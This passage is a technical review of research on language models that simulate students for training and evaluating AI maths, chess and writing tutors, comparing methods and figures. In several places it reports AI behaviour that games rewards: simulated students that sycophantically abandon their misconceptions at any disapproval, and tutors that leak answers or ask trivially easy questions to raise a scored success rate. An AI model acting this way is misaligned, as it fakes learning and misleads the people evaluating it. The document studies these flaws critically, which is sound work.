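A second problem is that the student may succeed with little help from what the tutor says. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, asked models to play a student who has just given a wrong answer that reflects a known misconception. The student then received one of three kinds of feedback: advice on the right misconception, advice on a different one, or only the news that the answer was wrong. A real student with a firm misconception should mostly change to the correct answer in the first case. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,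 the student in the maths environment, changed to the correct answer at these rates:

| Feedback | Arithmetic problems (Malrule) | Multiple-choice questions (Eedi) |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the right misconception | 73% | 66% |
| Addresses a different misconception | 68% | 59% |
| Only says that the answer is wrong | 59% | 51% |

Larger models were even less selective. GPT-OSS-120B corrected itself at least 93% of the time in every case. Do and colleagues conclude that the models drop the misconception at any sign of disapproval and solve the problem again from their own knowledge. A tutor that diagnosed the wrong mistake would therefore get nearly as much credit as one that diagnosed the right one.

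This probably inflates the solve rate less in the BigMath lessons, where the student fails three quarters of the problems by itself and, for many of them, has no hidden correct answer to fall back on. LearnLM's gain of 4.3 points also suggests that conversation alone helps this student little. A direct check would be to add a tutor that always replies "try again" and subtract its gain from the other tutors' gains. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues compare the student's performance after the lesson only with its performance before.

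The test by Macina and colleagues hides the tutor's words from the student, so it is no longer open-book, and it also uses a new problem. On the problem from the lesson, the student gained 0.22 with TutorRL-7B and 0.18 with the untrained model, where 1 would mean closing the whole gap. On the new problem, the gains were 0.13 and 0.14, so training gave no advantage. Hiding the tutor's words is harsh, since a real pupil remembers some of what a teacher says, but this test is closer than an open-book one to what people mean by learning.

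Changing the test doesn't stop leakage by itself. Macina and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter tutors on the new test, one with a rule that withheld the reward if the tutor leaked the answer or said something false, and one without it. The first gave away the solution in 31% of dialogues and the second in 61%, but the student's gain was almost the same, at 0.25 and 0.23. Without the rule, telling the student the answer no longer raised the reward but didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. They trained only one model of each kind, so the exact gap is uncertain.

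In *UCO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that a reward for correct answers does not distinguish understanding from repetition. They instead reward the tutor after every turn. Part of the reward depends on the probability the student model assigns to a set of correct replies written by a stronger model. The rest depends on whether the tutor's hint was one step less explicit than the kind that would help the student most. On the same 500 problems, with the same student and judge, their tutor achieved a gain of 30.2 points with 12.9% leakage.

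That is only slightly better than the λ = 1.25 tutor's 29.1 points and 15.1%, and the results for different λ varied by more than this. The first part of the reward, which is meant to capture understanding, also made little difference, since the gain without it was 28.6 points. A correct reply also becomes more probable when the tutor has just said it, so Wei and colleagues have not really avoided the problem they describe. Their better result is that the tutor helped Llama even though it had trained with a different student, Qwen2.5-14B.

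Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they trained with one student model, which cannot represent the variety of real learners, and that they covered only maths and tested no real pupils. They say true learning would show up in a delayed test of whether the student can transfer the topic to new problems. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* found that prompted students differ from real ones in how often they succeed and in the errors they make. Zhai and Gao instead train simulators on individual learners' records.

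### Predicting the student's next answer

*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* scores single tutor replies instead of simulating whole lessons. The score depends partly on how likely the student is to answer correctly next. This probability comes from LLMKT, a language model trained for knowledge tracing, which uses a student's past answers to estimate which skills they have mastered. LLMKT bases its prediction on the dialogue and the skills that the tutor's question requires. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, it gives the correct one the higher probability 76% of the time.

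The dialogues come from MathDial, a dataset in which crowd workers tutor a student played by GPT-3.5. The candidate replies come from the human tutor, GPT-4o and two smaller Llama models. GPT-4o also grades every reply from 1 to 10 on accuracy, useful hints, withholding the answer and other qualities. The combined score is

score = λ × (predicted chance of a correct answer) + (1 − λ) × (grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1).

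Here λ, normally 0.5, weights two goals against each other instead of acting as a penalty. Llama 3.1 8B first learns to imitate GPT-4o's replies. It then trains with DPO on 9,662 pairs of replies whose scores differ by more than 0.1.

One example from the paper shows what this scoring rewards. Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and the student has confused her income with her profit. The human tutor points out the confusion and tells the student to try again, and LLMKT predicts a 0.33 chance of success. GPT-4o works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total, which raises the predicted chance to 0.59. The trained tutor asks what $50 divided by 2 is, and the predicted chance is 0.84. GPT-4o, which also grades the replies, gives the last two a 10 each, so their combined scores are about 0.80 and 0.92.

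The trained tutor's question is a sensible first step, and unlike GPT-4o's reply, it leaves the later steps to the student. But the surest way for a tutor to get a correct next answer is to ask an easy question. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues treat it as a shortcut when simple sums like this one take the place of the student's reasoning. The DPO researchers acknowledge that their tutor sometimes asks only for simple arithmetic, though they say its questions usually demand more.

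The results on 3,101 test turns were:

| Source of replies | Predicted chance of a correct answer | GPT-4o's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| Llama after SFT on human replies | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama after imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

DPO clearly improved what it was trained to improve, and the grades stayed high. Imitating human tutors gave the worst grades, because many of the tutors' replies are short and just ask the student to try again. But LLMKT and GPT-4o supplied both the training scores and the test scores, so the table cannot show that a real student would answer correctly more often.

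A small human evaluation gave encouraging but weak evidence for the DPO tutor. Two university students ranked the replies for 50 turns by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. The DPO tutor did best, with an average rank of 1.75, against about 2.1 for both human tutors and GPT-4o. However, the rank correlation between the two raters was only 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and each agreed about as little with LLMKT. The researchers call the lack of testing with real students the most significant limitation of their work.

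### Separating what the student knows from what it says

Llama's mistakes in the BigMath lessons are genuine, but researchers can't choose them. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted a student whose knowledge and behaviour they could set separately. For each problem, a language model lists the pieces of knowledge that the solution requires, and fixed rules specify which pieces depend on others. The simulated student has a level of mastery for each piece and a profile of five traits: activeness, perseverance, comprehension, expression and attention.

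At every turn, the simulator first chooses what the student will do, such as attempt an answer, ask for help or go off topic. It then writes the reply, revises it if it doesn't fit the plan, and updates the student's mastery. Researchers can therefore create a student who knows the material but pays no attention, or one who tries hard without the necessary background.

The student runs on the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that the tutor starts from, so it has to pretend not to know things. It may behave like the simulated students Do and colleagues studied, which stopped pretending after any correction. Chang and colleagues confirm that students with higher ability settings answer more accurately, and that students' behaviour varies widely. These checks don't show whether a student keeps its misconception when the tutor addresses a different one. Experts who saw a real pupil's reply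 beside a simulated one told them apart 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For two older simulators, the figures were 63.3% and 65.3%, so the improvement is small.

In PEARL, a judge model grades the whole conversation on eight criteria: accuracy, avoiding leakage, completeness, manageable explanations, Socratic guidance (leading with questions), prompting reflection, adapting to the student, and emotional support. An incomplete lesson scores zero on all eight. The leakage rule is more lenient than in the other maths environments, as the tutor may explain a step directly once the student has tried it and is stuck. There is no final test, and although the simulator records what the student has mastered, the tutor gets no direct reward for increasing that mastery.

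Averaging the eight grades directly would let the most variable ones dominate, so Chang and colleagues compare each grade separately with the same grade for other lessons on the same problem, as GRPO does with a single reward, and then average the eight results. The comparison divides by the spread of the grades, so a tiny spread would turn trivial differences into large advantages. To prevent this, they first round each grade to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so that nearly equal lessons tie.

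A longer lesson gets a slightly lower grade, but it never scores below a lesson in a lower band. For example, a grade of 0.9 falls in the band from 0.8 to 1.0, and only the part above 0.8 shrinks, by 2% for each turn beyond the shortest complete lesson. After ten extra turns, the grade is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.88, still well above the next grade down, 0.7.

Chang and colleagues added these parts one at a time. Their own judge model gave the following scores out of 100.

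| Version of the tutor | Average score | Rounds per lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.6 | 5.3 |
| SFT on lessons with an older simulated student | 79.4 | 6.9 |
| SFT on lessons with PEARL's student | 81.5 | 6.8 |
| Adding reinforcement learning | 88.6 | 16.7 |
| Adding separate comparison of the eight grades | 91.0 | 16.4 |
| Adding rounding | 92.1 | 15.0 |
| Adding the length penalty | 92.9 | 6.9 |

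Reinforcement learning brought the largest improvement, but it also more than doubled the length of the lessons, much as happened with the CURIO tutor that was rewarded for accuracy at every turn. The length penalty reversed the increase in length, lowered the grade for Socratic guidance from 93.3 to 88.6, and raised most of the other grades.

The new student accounts for only 2.1 points, and only through the SFT data. Chang and colleagues did not repeat the reinforcement learning with a simpler student, so it is unclear how much separating knowledge from behaviour affects the final tutor. When they tested the final tutor and the original with the two older students, the final tutor scored 11.0 and 14.9 points higher, which suggests that it hadn't merely adapted to one simulator.

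The tutor's score from an outside judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, also rose, from 69.1 to 84.2. Its score for avoiding leakage rose from 41.1 to 76.5, and its score for prompting reflection from 37.0 to 82.6. Experienced teachers then compared anonymous pairs of lessons. Counting ties as half, they preferred the trained tutor to the original in 66% of pairs, but to GPT-5.1 in only 43% and to Gemini-3-Flash in 41%. GPT-5.1 had scored 51.6 for avoiding leakage, so the teachers evidently cared about other things as well.

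Teachers' choices also provide a check on the automatic judges. On 300 pairs of lessons, PEARL's judge agreed with two experienced teachers 82.0% of the time. The reward model from MathTutorBench, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used to confirm that their tutor taught well, agreed 50.7% of the time, which is about chance level. This is not a fair test of the reward model, which was built to score single replies rather than whole lessons, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating those win rates over human teachers as evidence of good lessons.

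## Comparing simulated students with real ones, turn by turn

Most of the tutors described so far trained against simulated students whose realism nobody had measured in much detail. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues measure it by stopping a recorded lesson just before a real pupil's turn, asking a language model to write that turn, and comparing the result with what the pupil wrote.

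The lessons come from Eedi, an online platform where British pupils of middle-school age chat with a trained tutor about a multiple-choice maths question. The researchers kept about 1,900 conversations and used 382 for testing. Pupils wrote an average of 4.11 words per turn, compared with 14.84 for tutors, and 62% of pupils' turns had three words or fewer.

The model always continues from the real conversation, even if it got the pupil's previous turn wrong. This keeps the comparison precise, but it also prevents the simulated student from drifting out of its role, as it might over a whole simulated lesson.

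### Seven ways to compare two replies

Scarlatos and colleagues score each simulated turn on seven measures:

- Dialogue act: whether both replies do the same thing. The options are answering a maths question, saying that one doesn't understand, asking for information, acknowledging the tutor and going off topic.
- Correctness: whether both replies are right or both are wrong. This counts only if the real pupil's turn was right or wrong, and "I don't know" counts as wrong.
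- Same error: whether the simulated reply contains a mathematically equivalent mistake. This counts only if the real pupil was wrong.
- Knowledge change: whether both replies change a knowledge-tracing model's estimate of the pupil's skills by a similar amount.
- Meaning: how close the two replies are in meaning, according to a model that turns texts into lists of numbers (cosine similarity).
- Shared words: how much of the wording appears in both replies in the same order (ROUGE-L).
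- Tutor's next reply: how probable the tutor's real next words would be after the simulated reply, according to a model fine-tuned on real tutors.

For the knowledge measure, the researchers sort all the estimated changes into five equal groups, numbered 0 to 4. They then take the average distance between the pupil's group and the simulated student's, divide it by 4, and subtract the result from 1. In one lesson, the pupil answers "c" and the simulated student answers "6/10", both correct. For the six skills involved, the pupil's changes fall in groups 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and the simulated student's all fall in group 3. The average distance is 8/6, so the score is 1 − (8/6)/4 ≈ 0.67. The difference in estimated changes makes sense because "c" could be a lucky guess.

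Another lesson illustrates all seven measures. Two fraction cards have a product of 1/6, one card is 5/8, and the pupil has to find the other. The pupil suggests doing the inverse, and the tutor asks what that would be. The pupil should divide 1/6 by 5/8 but writes "5/8 divided by 1/6?"

GPT-4.1, simply told to act like a student, writes "So, would I divide 1/6 by 5/8?" GPT-5 mini, which reasons before replying, works through the whole problem and gets 4/15. A small Llama model fine-tuned by the researchers on data from real pupils writes "5/8 divided by 1/6".

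| Measure | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 mini | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue act | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same error | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Knowledge change | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Meaning | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Shared words | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Tutor's next reply | 0.182 | 0.153 | 0.182 |

The correctness and error measures separate the replies well, but some of the others do not. GPT-4.1 scores 0.87 for meaning although its answer is the reverse of the pupil's. The tutor's real reply begins with "Nearly!" and corrects the pupil, yet the tutor model assigns it the same probability after GPT-4.1's right answer as after the Llama model's wrong one.

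The knowledge measure gives its top score to the least realistic reply. It uses a knowledge-tracing model to predict whether the pupil will answer the next question correctly. Tutors tend to ask something easier after a mistake, and have nothing left to ask after a full solution, so the predicted chance of a correct answer rises in both cases. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate depends heavily on how hard the next task is likely to be. The model is also not very accurate, ranking a right answer above a wrong one only 66% of the time.

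### How close the models came

The plain prompt closely adapts the one that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used for the student in their maths environment, but it runs on GPT-4.1 instead of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Other prompts add a personality profile, a similar real conversation as an example, or a summary of how the pupil behaves in the very conversation the model has to predict. GPT-5 mini instead gets a description of the scoring criteria.

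The fine-tuned students are Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, trained on real pupils' turns with SFT and, in some cases, then DPO. For DPO, the SFT model generated four candidate replies for each turn, and the researchers preferred those with higher average scores on the seven measures.

| Simulated student | Act | Correctness | Same error | Knowledge change | Meaning | Shared words | Tutor's next reply |
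|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.191 |
| GPT-4.1, personality profile | 52.7% | 60.4% | 3.1% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.194 |
| GPT-4.1, example conversation | 50.9% | 59.9% | 3.2% | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.191 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.191 |
| GPT-4.1, summary of the real conversation | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.194 |
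| Llama 3B, SFT | 66.5% | 55.6% | 8.2% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.203 |
| Llama 8B, SFT | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.204 |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.204 |

The fine-tuned models do better than the prompted ones on every measure except correctness and, if the summary prompt is included, errors. The gap is more convincing because three of the prompts had an unfair advantage. The researchers derived the profile, the summary and the choice of example from the real conversation, including the part the model had to predict.

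Pupils' errors are by far the hardest thing for the models to reproduce. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 makes the pupil's mistake about once in 45 opportunities, and the DPO model about once in 19. Even when given a summary of the pupil's errors, GPT-4.1 fails to reproduce more than four in five of them. GPT-5 mini does worst, perhaps because it uses its reasoning to solve the problem.

DPO slightly improves most measures, as expected since it trains on them, but it makes the simulated students' errors match real students' errors less closely. The researchers suspect that the SFT model produces the right error too rarely to give DPO enough good examples to learn from.

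The simulated students also write differently from pupils. GPT-4.1 with an example conversation writes 10.89 words per turn, more than twice as many as the pupils, and the DPO model writes only 2.28. When a tutor checks that a pupil is happy to enter the answer, the pupil replies "yes" and the SFT model replies "yes thank you", while GPT-5 mini writes a punctuated sentence saying that it will enter D.

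Students simulated by prompted models ask for information too often and too rarely acknowledge the tutor, chat or admit that they don't understand. Those simulated by fine-tuned models come closer to real students' mix of responses but hardly ever ask for information. Both kinds of model produce much the same responses whichever pupil they simulate, whereas some real pupils are terse, some talk a lot and some sound helpless throughout.

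### Why right answers score well

Prompted models do slightly better than fine-tuned ones on correctness because they mostly give right answers, and pupils' answers are most often right. *Who Am I?* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, used 1,775 other conversations from an online maths platform. Pupils gave 2,811 right answers and 2,087 wrong ones, so a simulated student that was always right would match them 57.4% of the time. Every simulator in the study did worse. The best matched the pupils 51.6% of the time, and GPT-5.4 with various prompts did so between 43.8% and 46.6% of the time.

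An experiment with the training reward supports the same conclusion. When Scarlatos and colleagues trained the 3B model with DPO on correctness alone, it scored best on correctness among the eight versions they compared, but last or joint last on five of the other six measures. A high correctness score is therefore poor evidence that a simulated student is realistic unless it also makes the same mistakes as the real student.

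Duan and colleagues also gave the models each pupil's history, which the original study lacked. GPT-5.4 still trailed the fine-tuned models, matching the act in at most 49.5% of turns and the error in at most 10.5%. An 8B Llama model did best, matching the act in 64.4% and the error in 14.9%. It used a profile of the pupil that a second model had learned to write from the pupil's recent answers and conversations.

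Some of a pupil's mistakes are evidently predictable, because removing the section on misconceptions from the profile reduced the match between simulated and real errors from 15.0% to 9.6% in one part of the data. But a pupil's full record of answered questions covered the relevant skill for only 64% of the turns, so the models often had little information to use.

### Do teachers agree with the measures?

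Language models produce most of these scores, so Scarlatos and colleagues asked three people with maths teaching experience to check 190 pupil turns. The evaluators knew which reply was real but not which method had produced each simulated one.

| | DPO, Llama 8B | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1, summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same act | 79.1% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| Same correctness | 63.8% | 60.9% | 71.0% |
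| Same error | 6.1% | 4.1% | 24.5% |
| Similar wording (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The methods rank in mostly the same order as before. The figures tend to be higher, probably because the evaluators judged only later turns, where the models had more of the conversation to work with. The error figures are consistent with 12 matches out of 49 for the summary prompt, 3 for DPO and 2 for the plain prompt, so DPO leads the plain prompt by only one turn, and the summary prompt's lead is much more reliable.

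The evaluators and the automatic measures agreed well on individual turns. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.73 for acts, 0.69 for correctness and 0.61 for errors. Between two evaluators it was 0.50, 0.72 and 0.62, so the automatic measures are about as reliable as a second person. Evaluators did not check the knowledge measure or the tutor's next reply, because the researchers thought people would find them too subjective to judge. These two were also among the measures that gave odd results in the lesson on fraction cards, and they deserve less weight.

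### The ceiling is unknown

A score of 68% for dialogue acts is hard to judge because nobody knows what a perfect simulator would score. The same pupil in the same situation might well write something else. Scarlatos and colleagues accept that the highest achievable score must be below 1, but they cannot say what it is. It could be very low for errors, since a careless slip can produce almost any number. Having experienced tutors predict the pupils' next turns, and scoring those predictions on the same measures, would give a rough estimate. Until somebody does this, the results are much better evidence about which simulator is closer to real pupils than about how close any of them is.

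When pupils' answers are unpredictable, a less realistic simulated student can also score higher on these measures than a more realistic one. In the follow-up, 57.4% of the answers were right. If nothing in the conversation predicts which ones, a simulated student that is right 57.4% of the time, at random, behaves exactly like the pupils as a group, but it matches the individual pupil's correctness with probability 0.574² + 0.426² ≈ 0.51. A simulated student that is always right scores 0.57.

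The same effect probably explains why the fine-tuned students give such short replies. They always choose the most likely next word, and the most likely reply in these lessons is very short. When the researchers let the models sample at random, the replies became longer and more varied, but the scores fell significantly. The more varied students might be better for training a tutor despite their lower scores.

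### Comparing groups instead of turns

The alternative is to let simulated students hold their own conversations and check whether, as a group, they behave like real pupils, without requiring any simulated turn to match a particular real one. *EvalConvoLearn* (Moreau-Pernet, 2026) provides software for this and criticizes the earlier study for testing only one turn at a time. The software sorts real conversations by the skill they practise and by what the pupil had already mastered. It runs simulated conversations for the same situations, then compares the real and simulated students on how often they reach a solution, what kinds of move and error they make, how many questions they ask and how long their turns are.

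Moreau-Pernet tested two simulated students on 66 Eedi conversations. Both ran on GPT-4.1-mini, one with summaries of its past conversations and the other with a list of the skills it had mastered. Both solved about 90% of the problems within the first seven turns, 56 percentage points more than real pupils. The test covered only three skills with eight conversations each, and real pupils spend their first turns on greetings, which may explain some of the gap. But these factors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

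The result also depends on the tutor. In the main test, the tutor's prompt contained replies by a real Eedi tutor as examples. When Moreau-Pernet removed these examples, the tutor's replies grew from 46 to 51 words on average, and the gap in solution rates widened to 61 points for one simulated student and 65 for the other. Longer replies may give away more of the solution. Two simulators are therefore comparable only if they are tested with similar tutors.

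Studies of simulated conversations often find that the simulated students are too competent. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu and Beigman Klebanov, 2026) examined 3,339 turns by simulated learners and found that they often knew more than their assigned profile allowed. More capable models generally did this less often, but letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (Song, Guo and Lin, 2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a prompt merely tells the model to be a novice. It proposes removing knowledge of certain concepts from the model itself, so that the model has something to relearn.

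Comparing groups can also miss a simulated student that is right as often as real pupils but at the wrong moments, for example just after a bad hint. Neither approach can fully detect this from recorded lessons, which contain the pupil's reaction only to what the tutor actually said. Adak and colleagues warn that a simulator can sound realistic but react unrealistically to the tutor's help. Do and colleagues found this when their simulated students corrected themselves after irrelevant advice.

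### What teachers noticed

Teachers who have worked with simulated students can describe problems that researchers didn't think to measure. In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had helped create the MathDial dataset by tutoring GPT-3.5 while it simulated a sixth-grader. Each teacher had held about 35 of these conversations on average.

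Ten of the 12 teachers found the simulated students rather attentive, whereas their own classes also include children with very little interest. Eight noticed no particular emotion. Half described the messages as positive overall, but all 12 said their real pupils mainly show negative feelings when confused, such as frustration, fear or embarrassment. Eight said some of their pupils give up or go quiet, which the simulated students never did. Several teachers found the messages too long and technical for a child. Some said the simulated students dropped their solution too readily when the teacher disagreed.

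Two thirds of the teachers said that the student sometimes seemed to lose track of the conversation, but just as many said that real pupils do this all the time. In the full MathDial dataset, teachers had rated 79% of the conversations as typical of a sixth-grader. Yet the simulated students wrote 68% of all the words, compared with between 12% and 34% for students in four sets of human lessons. (On Eedi, the averages per turn imply a share of about 22%.) Rating each conversation separately cannot reveal that an implausible number of the simulated students are talkative, cheerful and persistent, because some real children are like that.

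The interviews seem to contradict the Eedi results on one point. One teacher said that the simulated students asked no questions to help their understanding or connect ideas, while Scarlatos and colleagues found that prompted models ask for information too often. The models and prompts differ, but the definition of a question may also matter. GPT-4.1's reply about the fraction cards counts as asking for information, although it is an answer phrased as a question. A student can give many such replies without asking why a method works.

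The interviews are limited by the small sample of 12 teachers and the age of the model, GPT-3.5. Most of the teachers also thought that the lack of emotion might be due to communicating only in text. The findings on length and readiness to agree are the most secure, since later studies of newer models found the same.

### What a tutor might learn from such students

None of these studies trained a tutor on the students it examined, so what follows is inference.

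A simulated student that is right too often would probably do the most harm, because it affects the reward directly. The tutor would be rewarded for hints that would have failed with a real pupil, and would seldom need to explain things a second way. Training with GRPO would also become less efficient, because in many groups every lesson would succeed. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues partly avoid this by using a student that often fails, so the figures for GPT-4.1 probably overstate the problem in their environment, even though the prompt is nearly the same.

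If simulated students made different mistakes from real ones, the tutor would practise correcting errors that pupils seldom make. This might not matter much if the tutor learned a general way to find where a student's reasoning went wrong, but it would matter more if the tutor learned to expect particular errors and give a set remedy for each.

A pupil who writes "c" or "yes" may have understood, guessed or stopped listening, and a good tutor has to find out which. If the simulated student always explains its reasoning, the tutor doesn't need to learn to ask for it. The fine-tuned students would be better practice for this, but they almost never ask for information, so a tutor trained on them might lead every conversation and handle questions badly.

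If a simulated student never gets bored or gives up, the tutor loses nothing by giving a long, tedious lesson. The designers have to add a penalty themselves, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues do by having a judge reject long messages. The plain prompt makes the problem worse by telling the student to cooperate.

If all the simulated students behave alike, a tutor can use one teaching style and still do well in every lesson. Duan and colleagues give the simulator a pupil's history, while Zhai and Gao train it on individual learners' records. Either method should make adapting to the student worthwhile, provided that the simulated students differ in how they respond to help as well as in how they write.

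## StudentSim: how the choice of simulator changes the tutor

A simulated student trained on real learners' records ought to be better practice for a tutor than one that only follows a prompt. Yang and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois tested this with StudentSim, a method for building a separate simulated student for each real learner. They built 60 simulated students for chess, English writing and maths, then used StudentSim to train a chess tutor. Strong chess players rated this tutor above one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. Of the experiments described earlier, only PEARL's compared tutors trained with different simulated students, and only in the SFT stage.

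### Many learners first, then one

Few learners leave enough records to train a model on. In the English corpus, the median learner wrote three essays. StudentSim therefore trains a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters in two stages. In the first stage, the model trains on the pooled records of many learners and learns common mistakes and how to use a tutor's advice. The second stage copies the model for each learner and continues training each copy on that learner's records alone.

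| | Chess | English writing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Games on Lichess, a free chess site | Essays from an online language school | Answers on ASSISTments, a tutoring platform |
| Learners in the pool | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Records in the pool | 100,000 | 7,800 | 23,400 |
| Learners simulated individually | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Records for each of them | 1,000 | 73 | 153 |

A fifth of the training records include advice. Each of these contains a learner's real mistake, a tutor's comment on it and the correct answer. Language models wrote the chess and maths comments, and the English comments are templates filled with real teachers' corrections. None of the records shows what the learner did after reading the advice.

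Pooling helps. For three chess players, Yang and colleagues replaced the pool with the player's own 1,000 records, repeated 100 times, and StudentSim's accuracy in predicting the player's moves fell from 51% to 46%. The value of the second stage is less clear, because they do not report how the pooled model scores without it. In maths, the second stage makes only three updates to the model. StudentSim also reads a profile of the learner, including recent accuracy and typical errors, so some of its individual behaviour may come from the profile.

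The method may also need more data than most learners can supply. The 15 English learners were among the most active in the corpus, with at least 84 essays each.

### Fidelity and responsiveness

The accompanying benchmark, StudentSimEval, gives each simulated student two scores. Behavioural fidelity measures how closely the simulated student reproduces what the real student did without help. Guidance responsiveness measures how often the simulated student moves to the correct answer after reading a tutor's advice. Each subject needs its own version of both scores.

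| | Behavioural fidelity | Guidance responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | How often it chooses the move the player made | How often it switches to the chess engine's best move |
| English | How well the errors in its essay match the learner's, in number and type | How often it corrects a marked error exactly as the teacher did |
| Maths | How often it picks the student's own answer from four options | How often it switches to the correct option |

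The test records are all later than the training records and come mostly from learners working alone. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* instead compares replies turn by turn in real tutoring conversations.

| Simulated student | Chess: fidelity | Chess: responsiveness | English: fidelity | English: responsiveness | Maths: fidelity | Maths: responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.515 | 0.907 | 0.562 | 0.642 | 0.638 | 0.918 |
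| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.232 | 0.719 | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.612 | 0.710 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.216 | 0.766 | 0.472 | 0.388 | 0.512 | 0.694 |
| Maia2 | 0.454 | 0.272 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen before training | – | – | 0.513 | 0.020 | 0.492 | 0.613 |

The Maia2 model predicts human chess moves from the position and the player's rating. It cannot take advice as input, so its 0.272 is how often it picks the best move without advice.

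StudentSim has the highest score in every column, but the fidelity scores need careful interpretation. In chess, its prompt includes Maia2's five most likely moves with their probabilities, and GPT-5.4's prompt does not. Copying the first move on that list should score about 0.45. Yang and colleagues left the list out of GPT-5.4's prompt so that its score would reflect only its own model of the student, but StudentSim's score does not meet that standard. Maia2 is the fairer comparison, and StudentSim beats it by six points. The gain is modest but reliable, since the test covers 5,000 positions per player and StudentSim's score barely changed between training runs.

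In maths, StudentSim leads GPT-5.4 by only 2.6 points, or about 26 of 990 answers. A bigger problem is that the real students answered 70.6% of these questions correctly, so a simulated student that always chose the right answer would score 0.706, more than StudentSim or any of its rivals. Correctness in the Eedi conversations had the same weakness. A separate score for the questions that students got wrong would show whether StudentSim reproduces their mistakes, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

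The English score averages the similarity in total error rate with the mean similarity across seven error types. For two rates a and b, the similarity is 1 − |a − b|/max(a, b), or 1 if both are zero. Suppose a learner makes six spelling errors and four grammar errors per 100 words and none of the other five types. A flawless essay gets 0 for the total and 5/7 for the types, because it also lacks the five types of error that the learner never makes. It scores 0.36 without imitating any of the learner's errors, so a score near 0.5 is less impressive than it looks.

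### A student that always takes the hint

A more basic problem with responsiveness is that a simulated student would get a perfect score if it found the right answer after every piece of advice, whereas real players sometimes ignore advice, misread it, or replace one bad move with another. Adak and colleagues use the term "interventional fidelity" for how realistically a simulated student changes after different tutor actions. StudentSimEval doesn't measure this, because it compares the revised answer with the correct one rather than with a real student's.

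The training data tend to make StudentSim easy to teach, because every record with advice ends in the correct answer. In one chess trial, a version trained without such records switched to the best move 17% of the time. The rate rose to 83% when these records made up 2.5% of the pooled training data. StudentSim could not have learned from these data how a particular student would revise an answer, although Yang and colleagues describe it as doing so.

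The effect of the chess advice depends heavily on how much it reveals. The advice comes in four styles, and the table shows how often each simulated student switched to the best move.

| Style of advice | StudentSim | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the mistake and the correction | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| Compares several moves | 95.8% | 77.0% |
| Describes a plan | 90.8% | 62.2% |
| Asks questions (Socratic) | 76.5% | 51.7% |

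Yang and colleagues show all four styles for one endgame in which Black should have moved the king to f7. Three name that move, while the Socratic version leaves the player to find it. A high score in the other styles may therefore mean little more than that the simulated student can pick the recommended move out of a paragraph.

StudentSim's lead on Socratic advice is harder to explain away. In another example, a player pushes a pawn and misses a winning queen check. The tutor asks the player to compare the push with "a forcing queen move that gives check from the queenside". GPT-5.4 moves the queen to the wrong square and StudentSim moves it to the right one. StudentSim's move is stronger, but it may not be a more accurate imitation of a player who has just overlooked the check.

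Yang and colleagues explain in an appendix why they chose the correct answer as the target. They follow dynamic assessment, a form of testing in which a teacher helps the learner and then scores the result against a fixed standard. They argue that using each student's own reaction as the target would mix responsiveness with fidelity, and that collecting those reactions for every piece of advice would be very expensive. They also argue that training a tutor requires measuring whether its advice moved the student towards the intended answer.

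The cost is a real obstacle, but the other arguments are weaker. Dynamic assessment gives information about a learner because the learner is real. If a simulated student does well after help, this is evidence about the learner only if the learner would have done well too. The tutor would learn nothing from a student who ignored all advice, but the same is true of a student who understood all advice equally well. Training depends on the difference between advice that works and advice that doesn't, and that difference has to be roughly the same for real students.

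Do and colleagues offer a control that StudentSimEval lacks. Their Selective Flip Score is

SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G),

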